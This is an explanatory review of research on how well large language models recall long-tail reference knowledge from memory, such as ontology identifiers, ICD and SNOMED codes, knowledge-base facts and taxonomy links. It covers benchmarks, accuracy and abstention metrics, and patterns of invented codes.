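# How well large language models recall long-tail reference knowledge from memory

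## What reference knowledge is and how recall of it is measured

A reference work is a collection of short entries in a common format, which people look up one at a time and rarely read through. Thesauri, ontologies, code lists, knowledge bases and biographical dictionaries are all examples. A large language model is a neural network trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. In training it also learns many of the facts found in reference works, and it can state some of them without a search engine or document. Models can clearly do this for well-known facts such as the capital of France, but it is much less clear how well they can do it for the remaining entries, most of which concern things that few other texts mention.

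### What an entry looks like

The Getty, an art institution in Los Angeles, publishes the Art & Architecture Thesaurus, a controlled vocabulary for describing artworks and buildings. According to Getty's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a network of links between terms makes a vocabulary a thesaurus. The links are of three kinds. Equivalence links connect synonyms, one of which the editors prefer. Soergel's *Arts and Architecture Thesaurus* gives the example of "barrel vaults", which has the synonyms "cradle vaults", "tunnel vaults", "wagon vaults" and "wagonhead vaults", so a search for one can fetch documents that use another. Hierarchical links connect broader terms, such as "humanities", to narrower ones, including "linguistics" and "literature". Associative links connect terms that are related in some other way.

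An ontology is stricter in that it lists the concepts of a field, usually gives each one a code, and states how they relate. In the Gene Ontology, which biologists use to describe what genes do, the concept "kidney development" has the identifier GO:0001822. The *kidney development* page of ZFIN, a zebrafish database, adds the synonym "nephrogenesis" and a definition, roughly the progression of the kidney from its formation to its mature structure. The Institute for Systems Biology's *kidney development* page lists the parent concept, "organ development" (GO:0048513), and three children, "metanephros development" (GO:0001656), "mesonephros development" (GO:0001823) and "pronephros development" (GO:0048793). These identifiers are arbitrary, meaning that nobody could work them out from knowledge of biology. The mesonephros code comes directly after the kidney code, but the pronephros code is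 almost 47,000 places further on. Concepts do not have to be well known to be included. *Representing Kidney Development Using the Gene Ontology* describes a single collaboration with kidney researchers that added 522 terms.

Knowledge bases store each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. Wikidata, the open knowledge base that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia, contains the triple (Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, born in, Florence). *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?* (He, Wang and Wang, 2024) quotes a more obscure one, (Palaeontological Museum, Munich; architect; Leonhard Romeis). A triple is easy to turn into a question. For example, (Binary, author, Michael Crichton) becomes "Who is the author of Binary?"

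A minor biography is a handful of such facts about one person. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a set of 1,000 short factual questions, includes one about the day, month and year the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim was born. The answer is June 24, 1896. A model could get Racim's country and profession right but the day wrong, which would be an error in a biographical dictionary.

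*Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) lists Wikidata at 113 million entities and 1.62 billion assertions. YAGO 4.5, a cleaned-up knowledge base with a richer system of classes, has 50 million entities and 140 million assertions. DBpedia, which draws its facts from Wikipedia, has 3.8 million entities and 75 million assertions. Size is only a rough guide to variety, since by July 2026 Wikidata held 45.5 million entities for scholarly articles and 77.3 million for everything else.

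### Parametric memory and the long tail

What a model can state from its trained weights alone is its parametric memory. The usual kind of language model gives a text w₁, w₂, …, w_T the probability

p(w₁, …, w_T) = p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · … · p(w_T | w₁, …, w_{T−1})

and training adjusts the weights so that the texts in the training collection become more probable. If enough of them mention Racim's birthday, "24" becomes a likely continuation of "Mohammed Racim was born on June". There is no row for Racim anywhere in the model, and the same weights serve every other fact. They will also yield some fluent date whether or not training has left any trace of the right one, so a wrong answer looks just like a right one.

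How often training texts mention an entry therefore matters a great deal, and some entries are mentioned far more often than others. Under Zipf's law, a pattern first noticed in word counts, the item at rank r appears about 1/r times as often as the top item. In a dictionary of 1,000 people where the most famous has 1,000 mentions, the second would have 500, the tenth 100, the hundredth 10 and the last 1. The top ten would account for 39% of the roughly 7,500 mentions, while half of the dictionary would get two mentions or fewer. If people asked about each person in proportion to mentions, a model that had learned only the top hundred, a tenth of the dictionary, could answer 69% of questions.

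Real collections are similarly lopsided. He et al. filtered a 2022 copy of Wikidata down to 46 million triples about 10.5 million entities. More than 4 million of those entities appear only once or twice, and 530,000 appear more than 16 times. The filter had already removed subjects without a Wikipedia page, so the unfiltered tail is even longer. These counts measure how much Wikidata contains about an entity, which is only loosely related to how much text about it a model was trained on.

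In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) sampled 1.92 million scientific papers, of which 36.9% have at most two citations and only 178 have more than 4,096. To look more directly at what models read, they searched for a subsample of these papers in two open collections of training text, one of them 6.1 trillion tokens long. Papers with fewer than five citations had close to zero hits on average.

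### The LAMA study

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni et al., 2019) introduced the best-known early test of this recall, LAMA ("language model analysis"). It contains about 50,000 facts, most of them Wikidata triples. Each relation has a sentence template with two slots, such as "[S] was born in [O]". The test fills in the subject and leaves the object blank, and the model ranks about 21,000 candidate words for the blank. The paper counts a fact as known if the model ranks the correct word first.

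BERT-large, a Google model with 340 million parameters, was the strongest model Petroni and colleagues tried. For Conti's birthplace, it ranked Rome first and Florence a close second, followed by Naples, Milan and Bologna. It averaged 32.3% over 41 Wikidata relations, close to the 33.8% of a conventional fact-extraction system that was given sentences expressing the facts. They concluded that language models might one day become a viable alternative to knowledge bases extracted from text.

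However, a rule that always gives the most common object for each relation would have scored 22.0% on the same triples. In the same paper, BERT-large reached 74.5% on one-to-one relations such as "capital of", but only 1.4% on dates of birth, below the 1.9% scored by the most-common-answer rule. The birth-date result is more relevant to a biographical dictionary.

LAMA scores are also an imperfect measure of recall. Petroni and colleagues fairly argued that these were a lower bound, since a different wording might have drawn out more facts, but guessing raises scores. All five of BERT's guesses for Conti are Italian cities, and the name alone suggests Italy. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review of later work, describes experiments in which BERT guessed answers from surface cues like this, and others in which its accuracy fell steeply when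 researchers added an irrelevant statement or a negation. LAMA allowed only single-word answers, so neither "Leonhard Romeis" nor GO:0001822 could have been an answer.

### Accuracy, coverage and abstention

Later tests let the model write its answer freely, so it can also decline to answer. Suppose a model gets one question about each of a resource's 1,000 entries. It answers 400 questions, 300 of them correctly, and says it does not know the answer to the other 600, which count as abstentions. Its accuracy, the share of its answers that are correct, is 75%. Its coverage, the share of the whole resource that it reproduces correctly, is 30%.

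Benchmarks often report coverage under the name "accuracy". Haas and colleagues do this, and list actual accuracy, the score on attempted questions, separately. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 had almost the same accuracy on the questions they attempted, at 54.1% and 53.8%. But Claude Opus 4 attempted only about a third of the questions, so its coverage was 19.2%, compared with 50.9% for GPT-5.

A test that counts only right answers rewards guessing. Let the model in the example guess at the 600 entries it had left alone, and let one guess in ten be right:

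| | Abstains on 600 | Guesses on 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong / unanswered | 300 / 100 / 600 | 360 / 640 / 0 |
| Coverage | 30% | 36% |
| Accuracy | 75% | 36% |
| Hallucination rate | 14% | 100% |
| Omniscience Index | +20 | −28 |

The second model has higher coverage but would be a worse reference work. The last two rows use formulas from Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a test of 6,000 expert-level questions from the firm Artificial Analysis. If a model gives c correct, p partly correct and i incorrect answers and abstains a times, its hallucination rate is i / (p + i + a), the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get fully right. The index is 100 · (c − i) / (c + p + i + a), so a wrong answer lowers the score as much as a right one raises it, and an abstention leaves it unchanged. As Jackson and colleagues point out, a model that refused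 every question would score 0. That would have placed it fourth of the 36 models they tested in 2025, when the best score was 4.8.

Scores have since risen a lot. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version, leaves out questions that had become too easy. On this version, Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest index at 54, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest coverage at 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate at 4%.

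Two models that know equally much can have different error rates if one abstains more often. *KGHaluBench* (2026) asks models to write about an entity and compares the response with a description of it. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave a matching account for 38.8% of entities, but Llama made things up for 30.0% and Gemma for 58.7%, because Llama declined the remaining 31% and Gemma hardly ever declined. The wording of the prompt also matters. Jackson and colleagues tell the model that abstaining is better than a wrong answer, whereas Zhong and colleagues demand a list of names without giving the option to abstain, so error rates from the two tests are not comparable.

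An answer is unverifiable if the evidence the checker consulted neither supports nor contradicts it. Suppose that in the worked example, the checker can refute 60 of the 100 answers not marked right and finds nothing either way on the other 40. Accuracy is 75% if those 40 count as errors and 83% if they are excluded. The problem is mostly absent from fixed tests because they come with an answer key. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) discarded fewer than 5% of responses as ungradable or only partly right. The problem is more serious when the checker has to search the web, because an entry that few texts mention is hard for the checker to find evidence on, as well as hard for the model to recall.

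### Recognising an answer and producing one

A model may pick the right answer from a list but fail to produce it unaided. Zhong and colleagues asked GPT-4o who wrote each of 9,108 papers, first as an open question and then as a choice between the true author list and three lists of equal size from the same field. For papers with at most two citations, it produced almost no correct names. On the multiple-choice version, it scored 79%, on a scale where random guessing scores zero. They interpret the gap as a failure to retrieve knowledge the model has. Calderon and colleagues likewise distinguish facts a model has stored from facts it can recall.

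However, recognizing the right author list can take little knowledge. When the false lists differed from the true one by a single name, GPT-4o did about as well as before. When the false name belonged to a real collaborator of the first author, its score dropped but stayed far above chance. This suggests that GPT-4o succeeded partly by spotting a name that did not fit, which takes less than knowing who wrote the paper.

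Within one model, one of the two abilities can also change without the other. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), further training on example answers cut a model's score on open-ended trivia questions from 63.1 to 43.8, while its multiple-choice accuracy on the same facts hardly changed. People who use a model as a database have no list of options to give it, so the model has to produce the answer itself, and a multiple-choice score will tend to overstate how well it can do that.

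### Fixed tests and open-ended elicitation

All of these tests use questions chosen in advance, so they cover only what their authors thought to ask, and authors choose questions for reasons that have little to do with reference works. The questions in the parametric part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) reflect the interests of many users and have answers that Wikipedia explicitly supports. These rules are sensible for a general test, but they favour well-known facts over long-tail ones. Haas and colleagues cut an earlier set of 4,326 questions to 1,000, partly by removing near-duplicates. They thinned out a group of 119 questions on the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, which are the kind of facts a gazetteer contains. They also dropped questions that all the leading models answered correctly. A score of 50% on the remaining questions is adequate for measuring progress between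 models, but it doesn't estimate how much of any particular resource a model could write out.

LAMA is also limited by its size. Its 50,000 facts amount to about one for every 32,000 assertions in Wikidata. Ghosh and colleagues call the general problem availability bias and favour open-ended elicitation, in which researchers ask the model for everything it can state about one entity, then about each entity named in the reply, and so on. GPTKB, a collection of 100 million assertions from GPT-4.1, was built this way. The method can turn up facts that no test author would have thought of, but it has no answer key, so each statement needs checking against outside evidence and unverifiable ones accumulate. It also has no fixed list of entries to divide by, so it can measure accuracy but not coverage until someone compares the output with an existing resource.

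## Tests that ask for the codes of ontology entries

The most direct way to test recall of a reference resource is to give a model the label of an entry and ask for its identifier. The ontology is the answer key, so marking an answer only requires comparing two strings. Most of the published results come from models released in 2023 and 2024, so the older percentages below do not describe current models.

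### Why arbitrary codes make a clean test

Guessing raised scores on LAMA, but it rarely works when the answers are arbitrary codes. A model that gave the same code for all 42,854 Gene Ontology concepts would be right once. *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* (Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues, 2024) tests models on identifiers for this reason. If a model gives the right code, the code and the label must have appeared together in its training data.

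Some codes are less arbitrary than others. In *Mapping Biomedical Ontology Terms to IDs* (Do, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2024), GPT-4 gave the right gene symbol for 95% of protein names, but symbols such as GFAP, for glial fibrillary acidic protein, abbreviate the name. In ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, each further character narrows the diagnosis, so a model that knows the general category already has part of the code. Even Gene Ontology codes aren't completely arbitrary, since related concepts sometimes have consecutive numbers, though this would rarely be enough to work out all seven digits.

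A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the model may be able to describe the concept well and only lack its code. Do and colleagues note that GPT-4 can define a rare term accurately and still make up an identifier for it. They counted papers in PubMed Central, a full-text archive of biomedical research, that mention terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), which lists the abnormalities that diseases cause. On average, a term appears in about 22,000 papers and its code in one. A model's training data could easily contain thousands of mentions of ataxia and few or none of HP:0001251.

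### Four resources compared

Bombieri and colleagues tested models on every concept in the Gene Ontology and every term in Uberon, an ontology of animal anatomy. They also used the 11,494 ICD-10 codes with at most four digits and a sample of 30,000 Wikidata entities with a wide range of page views. They asked the chat models, in two short sentences, to give the ID for a label and write nothing else. Pythia-12B, an open model that only continues text, had to complete a sentence instead, such as one ending in "is GO:". The prompts included no examples, and an answer counted as correct only if the whole code matched. If several Wikidata entities shared a label, any of their codes was accepted.

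| Resource | Entries tested | Pythia-12B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-10 | 11,494 | 0.6% | 6.5% | 24.9% | 37.5% |
| Gene Ontology | 42,854 | 0.7% | 1.4% | 6.1% | 12.7% |
| Uberon | 15,543 | 0% | 0.03% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Wikidata | 30,000 | 0% | 0.01% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

GPT-4 got about 5,400 Gene Ontology codes right, 4,300 ICD-10 codes, 220 Wikidata codes and 200 Uberon codes. The prompt did not offer abstention as an option, so these figures are best read as coverage. The ICD-10 figure probably overstates GPT-4's recall. Bombieri and colleagues count 73,201 codes in the full classification, but they left out the longer ones, which stand for more specific and mostly rarer diagnoses.

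The ranking of the four resources roughly follows how often people write a code next to its label. Hospitals and insurers use ICD-10 codes constantly. By December 2023, the main Gene Ontology paper had 38,553 citations on Google Scholar and the Uberon paper had 686. People who write about a Wikidata entity hardly ever mention its Wikidata number. GPT-4 could therefore recall many facts about the 30,000 entities in the sample and still get only 0.7% of their codes right.

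Pythia provides the most direct evidence for this explanation because its developers disclosed its training data, which included a large amount of text from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. Bombieri and colleagues found that 15,494 of the 15,543 Uberon codes do not occur in PubMed, and Pythia got no Uberon codes right. It did slightly better on the Gene Ontology and ICD-10, many of whose codes appear in PubMed.

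### How closely recall follows frequency

To test the explanation on single resources, Bombieri and colleagues used Google to count the web pages that contain both an entry's exact label and its code. They sorted the entries into 50 groups, from the rarest pairs to the most common, and compared this order with the share of codes the model got right in each group. For GPT-4, the rank correlation, which would be 1 if the two orders agreed perfectly, was 0.98 on the Gene Ontology and 0.92 on ICD-10. GPT-4 got every code right in some of the most common Gene Ontology groups but only 13% overall, because the rare groups are much larger than the common ones. GPT-3.5 got none right in a sample of 20 from the rarest group.

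However, these correlations use group averages, which hide most of the variation between individual entries. Suppose there are 50 equally large groups, and a model gets 1% of the codes right in the rarest group, 2% in the next, and so on up to 50% in the most common. The rank correlation between how common a group is and its average score is exactly 1. But the correlation between an entry's group and whether the model gets that entry right is only 0.33, because half the answers are wrong even in the best group.

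Do and colleagues calculated the correlation, term by term, between GPT-4's accuracy and the number of PubMed Central papers that contain the term's code. It was 0.33 for HPO and 0.31 for 1,839 Gene Ontology terms. The correlations with the number of papers that contain the term itself were much weaker, at 0.03 and 0.14. So GPT-4's recall of a code depends more on how often the code appears in papers than on how often the term does, and a well-known concept with a rarely printed code is still hard.

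Correlations of 0.3 probably understate the link, because a few codes have very high counts and the outcome is only right or wrong. A fairer measure is the probability that a randomly chosen code GPT-4 got right has a higher count than a randomly chosen code it got wrong, with ties counted as half. This was 90% for the Gene Ontology terms and 83% for HPO, where chance would give 50%. Frequency is a good guide to which entries a model is more likely to know, but it can't establish whether the model knows a particular entry.

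Paper counts also leave much of GPT-4's recall of HPO codes unexplained. Do and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts success from the number of papers containing a code. The curve gave only 462 terms a better than even chance, and GPT-4 got 57% of those right, against 7% of the other 18,338. Because the second group is much larger, it accounts for about 1,240 of the 1,504 codes that GPT-4 got right. GPT-4 must have learned most of those 1,240 from other texts or from very few mentions. PubMed Central contains only a small part of its training data, and the ontologies are also on the web.

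### Terms that nobody uses

Records of how curators use an ontology are a better guide for HPO. Curators annotate each disease with HPO terms for its signs, and each protein with Gene Ontology terms for properties such as where in the cell it is found. Databases then publish the codes in long lists. *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers* (Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, then Meta's largest open model, could give the codes of 18,988 HPO terms and 4,023 Gene Ontology terms for parts of the cell. GPT-4o got 8.8% of the HPO codes and 17.8% of the Gene Ontology codes right, and Llama got 9.3% and 16.7%.

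They then compared nine possible predictors of success:

- the number of PubMed Central papers containing the term
- the number containing its identifier
- the number of times curators had used the term in annotation
- whether they had ever used it
- the length of the term
- whether the digits of the identifier begin with 000
- how varied the characters of the identifier are
- how deep the term lies in the hierarchy
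- whether it has any narrower terms below it

Most of the strongest predictors related to a term's use. Curators had never used 40.4% of the HPO terms or 54.4% of the Gene Ontology terms, and the models gave the right code for only 0.3% and 0.4% of these, respectively. Hier and colleagues call such regions "ontology deserts". Since these unused terms account for almost none of the correct answers, the overall scores imply that the models got about 15% right among the HPO terms that curators had used, and between 36% and 39% among the Gene Ontology terms that curators had used.

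Depth, length and the other structural features added little, but together the nine predictors separated successes from failures well. For HPO, a term that the model got right had a higher predicted chance of success than one it got wrong in 94% to 95% of random pairs. Hier and colleagues also report that their predictions for HPO were correct 93% to 95% of the time, which is only slightly better than the roughly 91% they would have achieved by predicting failure for every term.

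Unexpectedly, both models did much better on HPO codes that begin with 000, about a third of the total, even after controlling for the other eight features. Hier and colleagues suggest this is because models split text into short pieces called tokens, and codes that begin with 000 may split more regularly. But the effect was negligible for Gene Ontology codes, which also have seven digits. Another possibility, which the study did not test, is that low numbers tend to belong to older HPO terms, which have had more time to spread to parts of the web that annotation lists and PubMed Central don't cover.

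The choice of terms also has a large effect on the percentage of codes a model gets right. For the same branch of the Gene Ontology, Do and colleagues found that GPT-4 got 599 of 1,839 codes right, or 33%, nearly twice GPT-4o's rate in the later study. GPT-4o was not necessarily worse, because it got about 716 codes right from a list that was more than twice as long and contained less common codes, which appeared in 10 papers on average, compared with 17 for GPT-4's list. Leaving out unused terms makes a model's coverage of the ontology look much higher than it is.

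### Billing codes

In medical billing, too, a small number of codes account for most of the use. *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders* (Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues, 2024) gave four models the official description of every billing code that the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York had used in a year. The set included 15,950 codes from ICD-10-CM (the American version of ICD-10), 7,697 from its predecessor, ICD-9-CM, and 3,673 from CPT (the American list of procedure codes).

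The November 2023 version of GPT-4 got 33.9% of ICD-10-CM codes right, up from 27.5% for the March version. It also got 45.9% of ICD-9-CM codes and 49.8% of CPT codes right. GPT-3.5 got between 18% and 32%, Gemini Pro between 5% and 11%, and Llama 2 70B under 3%. The test included only codes that Mount Sinai doctors had used, so accuracy across all of ICD-10-CM was probably lower.

Soroush and colleagues also drew 200 codes from each system in proportion to how often the hospitals used them. The same GPT-4 got 75.5% of these right for ICD-10-CM, 78.5% for ICD-9-CM and 83.5% for CPT. The median ICD-10-CM code had been used 9 times in the full set and about 1,700 times in the sample. GPT-4 would therefore be right about three times in four on codes as they come up in a clinic, but it would reproduce only a third of the full code list, and only the second figure is relevant to replacing a reference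 resource.

The choice of codes tested may also explain some of the very high scores in the literature. *AI integration in nephrology* reports that ChatGPT with GPT-4 assigned kidney-related ICD-10 codes with 99% accuracy, and presents this as a marked contrast to the results of Soroush and colleagues. A single specialty repeatedly uses a fairly small set of codes, so a model can score well on them and still recall the classification as a whole poorly.

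When GPT-4 got an ICD-10-CM code wrong, it usually got part of it right. About 86% of its wrong codes had a run of at least three correct characters, and Soroush and colleagues found that errors were most likely after the third. *Automated Translation of Chronic Disease Diagnosis Codes* reports a similar pattern when GPT-4 converted 1,272 codes from the Canadian version of ICD-10 into ICD-9-CM. With the best prompt, it got 48.6% right at five digits and 84.3% at three. The first three characters give the general category of disease, so a wrong code is often in the right category, but it is still wrong for billing because insurers pay by the full code.

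A nearly correct code is less useful in an ontology whose digits have no meaning. GO:0060219 is the code for the development of light-sensitive cells in the eye, but changing one digit gives GO:0060519, which concerns cell adhesion in the growing prostate. Bombieri and colleagues therefore also compared the labels of the wrong codes with the requested labels. They divided the number of words two labels share by the total number of distinct words in the two labels, so "heart valve morphogenesis" and "heart trabecula morphogenesis" score 2/4, or 0.5. GPT-4's wrong Gene Ontology answers averaged 0.34 and Pythia's 0.15. Some overlap is due to chance because many labels contain stock phrases such as "regulation of", but GPT-4's errors were clearly closer in meaning to the requested labels than Pythia's.

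On ICD-10, though, GPT-4's average was only 0.008, which is hard to reconcile with the near misses that Soroush and colleagues found. Bombieri and colleagues also report that correcting one of GPT-4's wrong ICD-10 codes took 5.4 single-character changes on average. The codes are only about that many characters long, so a difference in formatting may have hidden the similarities.

Lee and Lindsey (2024), in *Can Large Language Models abstract Medical Coded Language?*, ran the test in reverse, giving models an ICD-10 code and asking for the name. They tested general models, including GPT and Llama 2, and Meditron, a model trained on medical text. They concluded that the models did poorly in this direction too.

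### Codes that do not exist

Most of the wrong codes in these tests belonged to a different entry, and the rest did not exist. Bombieri and colleagues found that invented codes made up 8% of GPT-4's wrong answers on the Gene Ontology, 15% on Wikidata, 16% on Uberon and 30% on ICD-10. Soroush and colleagues found 3% on ICD-9-CM, 6% on CPT and 18.5% on ICD-10-CM. Weaker models often invented more; for example, nearly half of Llama 2's wrong ICD-9-CM codes did not exist.

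GPT-4's wrong Gene Ontology answers were real codes 92% of the time. A random seven-digit number would be a real code about 0.4% of the time, since there are ten million such numbers and fewer than 43,000 Gene Ontology concepts. Real codes cluster in certain ranges, which improves the odds of guessing one, but chance could hardly account for 92%. Across the whole test, GPT-4 wrote about 11,100 different real codes and matched about 5,400 of them to the right label. It seems to have learned thousands of codes without reliably learning what they stand for.

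Models that recall fewer codes correctly also tend to repeat the same few codes. Pythia gave only 30 different codes for the 15,543 Uberon labels. In the study by Soroush and colleagues, GPT-3.5 repeated each of its wrong ICD-10-CM codes 94 times on average, and GPT-4 fewer than four times. Bombieri and colleagues found that the Gene Ontology codes Pythia, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 repeated most were disproportionately those common on the web, but GPT-4 showed no such bias.

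A real code given for the wrong term is worse for users than an invented code because it is harder to detect. A program can reject invented codes by checking them against the official list, but more than nine in ten of GPT-4's Gene Ontology errors would have passed this check. To catch those errors, the program would have to compare the code's official label with the label in the question, and a program that has the official labels could look up the code without the model.

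### Tests of newer models

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of these label-to-code tests on models from 2025 or 2026 working without tools. Current models would probably do better, since scores on other recall tests have risen a great deal since GPT-4. More exposure to the codes can also help. In *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models*, training on 74,260 pairs of ICD-10 codes and descriptions raised exact matches from under 1% to 97%.

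The closest recent evidence is on SNOMED CT, a very large ontology of clinical terms. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) gave three models hospital discharge summaries with phrases marked and asked for the SNOMED CT code of each. The models could not search or consult the ontology. The last column of the table gives codes missing from the American release of March 2025.

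| Model | Expected code | Another real code | Code not in the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 56% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 41% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 42% | 19% |

These figures are not comparable with GPT-4's 13% on the Gene Ontology or 37% on ICD-10. The phrases came from clinical notes, and many were abbreviations, so a model had to work out what the doctor meant before it could recall a code. Common concepts also appeared many times. Born and colleagues work for Emtelligent, which sells software for this task, and they used that software to produce much of the answer key. They acknowledge that this favours their product. Some of the 41% to 56% in the middle column may be reasonable codes that are slightly broader or narrower than the expected one.

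Whether a code is invented does not depend on the answer key in this way. When each distinct code is counted once, 34% of the codes from Claude Opus 4.6 were not in the release, along with 38% from GPT-5.2 and 52% from Claude Sonnet 4.5. These shares are higher than those in the table because most invented codes occurred only a few times. Every SNOMED CT code ends in a check digit, which is calculated from the other digits by a fixed formula. Nearly all of the missing codes broke the formatting rules, usually because this digit was wrong, so a short program could reject them without access to SNOMED CT.

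Other errors were harder to detect. Around 4% of the distinct codes were real but retired, and some came from extensions that particular organisations, such as Britain's National Health Service, had made to SNOMED CT. GPT-5.2 sometimes gave codes from LOINC, a separate vocabulary for laboratory tests. For MCV, a measure of red blood cell size, it gave both the correct LOINC code and one for the largest dimension of a tumour.

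Born and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.04) between how often a concept occurs in discharge summaries and how often the models invented a code for it. Their study measured a different kind of frequency from the earlier ones, so the result need not contradict them. Doctors often write "MCV" but rarely write its SNOMED CT code next to it. Several of the phrases for which the models invented the most codes were routine blood-test abbreviations like this one, which fits the finding that exposure to the code matters more than exposure to the term.

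GPT-5 also made up codes in *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery* (Lehmann, Wilhelmy and colleagues, 2026). The researchers pasted 100 reports of brain tumour operations into the ChatGPT website and asked for the German procedure codes. GPT-5 coded 44 reports fully correctly and made 105 errors that the study counts as hallucinations, either codes that do not exist or real codes with the wrong meaning. Attaching the official catalogue cut the hallucinations to 51 but left the number of correct reports at 44, while a set of coding rules for this operation raised that number to 79. The low score was therefore mainly due to unfamiliar coding conventions and is weak evidence of how many codes GPT-5 could recall.

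Some developers no longer rely on models for identifiers. The procedure for building *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), a benchmark of artificial patient records, discards every SNOMED CT code that the language model proposes and finds the code by matching the name against the ontology. *Frontier LLM-based agents can overcome the ontology curation bottleneck for natural phenotypes* (2026) tested models on describing the traits of organisms in ontology terms, with a program to validate their output. The leading commercial models did this about as consistently as human experts, but two smaller open models running on a laptop made up identifiers or gave up on the validator, and neither finished the task.

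## Tests of thesaurus terms, definitions and hierarchies

A model that cannot give the code for a thesaurus entry may still know the rest of the entry. For "barrel vaults", the rest includes the definition, the broader term it belongs under, the synonym "tunnel vaults", and the fact that Getty's editors prefer "barrel vaults". This content is harder to test than a code because a definition can be worded in many ways and the thesaurus may omit a valid English synonym. Nobody seems to have asked a model to write out a whole thesaurus and compared the result with the original. In most published tests, the model is asked either to confirm a link stated in the question or to choose headings for a book, which takes judgement as well as memory.

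### Questions about parents and children

The broadest test of hierarchies is now rather old. In *Are Large Language Models a Good Replacement of Taxonomies?*, Sun, Xin and colleagues (2024) tested 18 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on ten taxonomies, hierarchies in which each entry is a type of the entry above it. The smallest has eBay's 595 shopping categories, and the largest is the NCBI taxonomy of organisms, which genetic databases use and which has 2.19 million entries.

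The test used random entries from each level below the top. Some questions asked whether an entry was a type of its actual parent, and these were balanced with questions that named a false parent. In the easy version, the false parent could be any other entry on the true parent's level. In the hard version, it was an "uncle", meaning a sibling of the true parent. If a shop lists pencils under stationery, an uncle of pencils is another category listed alongside stationery. A multiple-choice version offered the true parent and three uncles.

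One example from Glottolog, a catalogue of the world's languages, starts with Hailu, a variety of Hakka Chinese. The first question is whether Hailu is a type of Hakka-Chinese, the second is whether Hakka-Chinese is a type of Middle-Modern-Sinitic, and the last is whether Sinitic is a type of Sino-Tibetan. GPT-4 got the first two wrong and the rest right. The last is the easiest to guess because the two names are similar.

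The table gives GPT-4's results on the hard yes-or-no questions and on the multiple-choice version.

| Taxonomy | Entries | Yes-or-no: correct | Yes-or-no: "I don't know" | Multiple choice: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eBay (shopping) | 595 | 92% | 0% | 95% |
| Google (shopping) | 5,595 | 86% | 1% | 93% |
| Amazon (shopping) | 43,814 | 81% | 5% | 85% |
| Schema.org (types of web data) | 1,346 | 73% | 19% | 91% |
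| ACM (computer science topics) | 2,113 | 71% | 2% | 79% |
| GeoNames (types of place) | 689 | 65% | 0% | 70% |
| Glottolog (languages) | 11,969 | 63% | 15% | 68% |
| ICD-10-CM (diseases) | 4,523 | 92% | 0% | 96% |
| OAE (adverse medical events) | 9,547 | 82% | 4% | 90% |
| NCBI (organisms) | 2,190,125 | 65% | 13% | 70% |

GPT-4 did best on shopping and much worse on languages and organisms. Sun and colleagues attribute this to how much text about each subject is on the web. ICD-10-CM is an exception among the specialised taxonomies, which they suggest is because it is used in insurance billing. Adding examples to the prompt or asking for step-by-step reasoning hardly changed the best models' scores.

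In most of the taxonomies, accuracy also fell from the top level to the bottom, although most models still got around 80% right at every level of the shopping taxonomies. The overall scores underweight the bottom levels. For example, Glottolog's lowest level holds 62% of its entries but supplied only 25% of the questions, so GPT-4 would probably score below 63% on a random sample of Glottolog entries.

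### Why yes-or-no scores overstate recall

Random guessing would get half of these questions right. On Glottolog, GPT-4 answered 63% correctly and 22% incorrectly, and responded "I don't know" to the other 15%. If all its wrong answers were guesses, it probably guessed about as many correctly, which leaves around 41% that it answered correctly without guessing. The same correction gives 44% for NCBI and 31% for GeoNames, but about 85% for eBay. These figures may still overestimate recall, because a model can reject a false parent without being able to name the true one.

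Claude 3 Opus got only 24% of the Glottolog questions right, mainly because it answered "I don't know" to 71% of them. Of the questions it attempted, it got about 85% right, compared with 74% for GPT-4.

Another problem is that a child's name often contains its parent's. The plant species *Verbascum chaixii* belongs to the genus *Verbascum*, and a short program could find this by comparing the names. On the middle levels of the NCBI taxonomy, even the best models did only slightly better than chance, but most improved suddenly at the species level. Species make up 94% of the NCBI entries, so a test on randomly chosen entries would have consisted almost entirely of questions like this. Sun and colleagues think similar names also explain the high scores on adverse events.

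To replace a taxonomy, a model would have to produce the links itself. Glottolog has 1,366 groups on its second-lowest level, so a random guess at a language's group would be right less than 0.1% of the time. Listing all the narrower terms of a concept is even harder, because the list must have no omissions or wrong additions. If a concept had 20 narrower terms and a model had an independent 90% chance of recalling each one, it would give the complete list only 12% of the time. A model that can name a term's parent may still be unable to name the parent's other children.

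Researchers usually ask models for narrower terms to extend a taxonomy. In *ReLTEx* (2026), the prompt lists the existing children of a concept and asks for a set number of new ones at the same level of detail. A second model then judges whether each suggestion is a sensible type of the parent. This is a reasonable way to find gaps in a taxonomy, but it can't measure recall, because the prompt includes the existing entries.

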